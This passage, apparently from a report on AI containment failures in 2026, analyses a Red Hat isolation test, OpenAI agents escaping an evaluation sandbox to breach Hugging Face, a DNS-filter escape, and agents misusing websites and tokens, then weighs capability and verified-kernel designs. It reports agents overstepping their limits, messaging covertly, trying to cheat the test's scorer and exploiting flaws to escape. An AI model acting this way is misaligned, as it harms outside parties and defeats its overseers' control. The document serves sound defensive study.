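In July 2026 Red Hat tested what happens when the kernel has a flaw. It ran the same coding agent in a small virtual machine, in OpenShell, and in OpenShell inside the virtual machine, and tried two attacks on each set-up. One sent secrets from the agent's environment to an outside program, and the other used Copy Fail, the flaw that had been in Linux for nearly a decade.

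| Attack | Virtual machine only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending out secrets | succeeded | blocked | blocked |
| Linux kernel flaw | blocked | succeeded | blocked |

The secrets leaked from the virtual machine because it doesn't check network traffic. OpenShell failed to stop the attack on the kernel flaw even with all its protections on, and the damage reached another container on the same computer. Red Hat points out that OpenShell's policy checker shares a kernel with the agent, so this kind of attack might alter the checker. That would violate Anderson's first requirement, that the checker must be tamperproof.

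Red Hat sells the combination of layers it recommends, and it had already argued that each layer would miss one of these attacks. It also ran the command that sent out the secrets itself, instead of using an injection to make a model run it, which was reasonable because a boundary should hold whatever the model does. But the test used only two attacks, each matched to a known gap, so it can't show how often both layers together would stop an attacker who looks for new gaps.

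### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents found new gaps that same month while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access and weren't supposed to communicate with one another, but they could install software through Artifactory, a commercial package server that OpenAI ran on its own network and that fetched packages from the internet.

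OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents used the server to exchange messages, then exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. They found login tokens that users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had exposed publicly. They used these tokens and further flaws to break into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

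METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were probably impossible, and they believed the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the break-in gained them nothing.

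METR's figures are the best available, but they are approximate. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Several boundaries failed in different ways. Sending the messages didn't always require exploiting a flaw, because OpenAI had given the agents a shared login to a server that didn't keep its users apart. On 9 July, an agent that had gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to reach the internet, and the second layer, OpenAI's network controls, blocked the attempt. The agent then got out through the package server, a permitted route that bypassed those controls.

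The Stack reported, based on OpenAI's early disclosures, that the sandboxes' design was not the problem. That fits how the agents reached the internet, but not everything that followed. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take over the host machine. Green notes that the flaw was weeks old and OpenAI hadn't patched it. In a separate run that day, agents regained administrator access to the package server using keys that earlier agents had left behind.

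Staff also missed chances to stop the agents. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff traced it to the test but advised that the run could continue. OpenAI took the package server offline on 5 July and later rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

### Other incidents in 2026

On 20 September a research model at OpenAI escaped another restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). While trying to answer a research question, the model contacted an outside chatbot through a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses by name. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and someone ended the run by hand two and a half hours later.

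OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

Other incidents involved agents that already had the access they misused. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents were supposed to attack a simulated network but also had open access to the internet. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol model reused a token that another laboratory's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside services. The institute thinks this may have happened partly because nobody had told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet.

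On 9 October Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. Fortune reported that one model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam, but objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it.

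A smaller case shows the danger of leaving a secret where an agent can read it. TechSpot describes an internal OpenAI model that published a researcher's access token in a public code repository while trying to cheat on a mathematics task.

In an outside test by Trail of Bits, which Schneier quotes, a model built for security work escaped an off-the-shelf virtual machine. Even a feature such as the machine's display added code that could be attacked.

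### What failed in each case

The table includes Cowork's upload of stolen files to an approved domain for comparison.

| Incident | What failed | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents exchanged messages | Agents that were meant to be separate shared a server and a login | configuration |
| They reached the internet | The package server had unknown flaws | large commercial service |
| They took over the machine under a container | Linux had a known flaw that OpenAI hadn't patched | general-purpose kernel |
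| A model contacted a chatbot in September | The DNS filter had a gap, and the automatic shutdown didn't work | configuration and stopping |
| Cowork uploaded files to an attacker's account | Anthropic's proxy checked only the domain | home-made software |
| A model escaped a virtual machine in an outside test | The virtual machine had too much code to attack | large general-purpose software |
| Agents misused websites and outside accounts | The agents had broad internet access | granted authority |
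| A model published a researcher's token | The model could read the token | granted authority |

Anthropic's experience with its own proxy suggested that custom code was the weak spot, but OpenAI's package server was an established commercial product. Each was on the only permitted route, and each could do things for the agent that its owner hadn't intended. The package server was also far too complex to meet Anderson's third requirement, that people can analyse the whole check.

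### What capabilities or a verified kernel would have changed

OpenAI's agents needed the package server only to install software. In an object-capability design, each agent could have held a reference to an object with a single function, which returns a named package from an approved list. Agents couldn't have used it to leave each other notes or to make the server contact Hugging Face, because it would have had no function for storing files or fetching arbitrary addresses. The designers would also have had to hide each agent's requests from the others, since METR found that agents first noticed one another through the server's record of what it had fetched.

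But the program behind that object would still have to process requests from hostile agents, and it could have a bug. An agent that used such a bug to take control of the program would gain every reference the program held, including any unrestricted connection to the internet.

A verified kernel has the same limitation. It would confine a compromised package server to its partition and enforce the configured network routes, but one of those routes would still lead outside because the server needs it to do its work.

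Builders can narrow that route. Following Rushby, they could put the part of the server that fetches packages in one partition, with access to a few named sources, and the part that answers agents in another, with no network access. A small checking program between them would pass on only approved packages. An agent that took over the second part would have no direct connection to the internet. It could still tamper with software that other agents install, so each sandbox would have to verify what it received. One of OpenAI's agents did replace a trusted item in the package server's store with its own software, though OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran it.

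A verified kernel would have made the most difference on 19 July. If the container had been a Linux guest on seL4, a flaw in Linux would have given the agents control of only their own partition, as long as the proofs' assumptions held. The HACMS red team started with control of such a partition and couldn't break out. But OpenAI's research machines are presumably large servers with many cores, which seL4's proofs don't yet cover.

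Neither design would have protected Hugging Face once the agents were online. Its users' tokens worked for anyone who had a copy, which is the weakness of capabilities that are just strings of bits. If Hugging Face had tied each token to one client, as AgentCap ties its tokens to one agent and session, tokens copied from public pages would have been much less useful.

The September escape went through a filter that someone had to configure correctly. In an object-capability system, an agent without a reference to the DNS service couldn't have used it. On a separation kernel, a reviewer could have checked a short list of routes to see whether the agent's partition had access to the service. People can still grant access by mistake in both designs, but the mistake is easier to notice.

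Capabilities would also have helped with some of the website incidents. An agent that only needs to read pages could hold an object that fetches them but can't submit forms, which would have stopped the false tip to the police. An agent whose job includes filling in forms would need an object that allows submissions, and no simple rule could separate a false tip from a true one. A verified kernel would have made no difference, because the agents were using access they were supposed to have.

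### What the laboratories changed

On 20 July, OpenAI first blocked the research sandboxes' access to the package server, and it later removed the server from that environment. It also required every research sandbox of this kind to run in a small virtual machine. It plans to add a second set of network controls outside the sandbox, and further controls to stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits.

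That plan still allowed some research jobs to use live web pages, case by case. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported on 23 October that, after the September escape, OpenAI would no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training. Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

This change addresses the July failure most directly of all, because a proxy with no internet connection can't be used to reach the internet. But companies can do this only where agents don't need live access. An invoice agent has to receive mail and pay suppliers, so its owner still has to secure an outside connection.

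OpenAI also continually uses its strongest models to attack its own boundaries, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that in the first round, the models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI could then repair those gaps before it resumed training. But such tests can't show that no gaps remain, and the next model may be better at finding them than the models that did the testing.

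OpenAI also now uses software to read the reasoning of its more capable models during training and evaluation if they use tools. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

Since November, a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, a large improvement on September. At the average rate in METR's figures of one message every six or seven seconds, the agents in July would have exchanged about five messages in that time. But somebody has to give the order first, and in June the people on call saw an alert and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

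OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should also have to document why a training run is safe before they continue it. Ideally they would write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats this as a long-term aim because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. A safety case could cover the boundary by following seL4's example and listing every assumption that has to hold, including which services the agents can reach and what those services can reach in turn.
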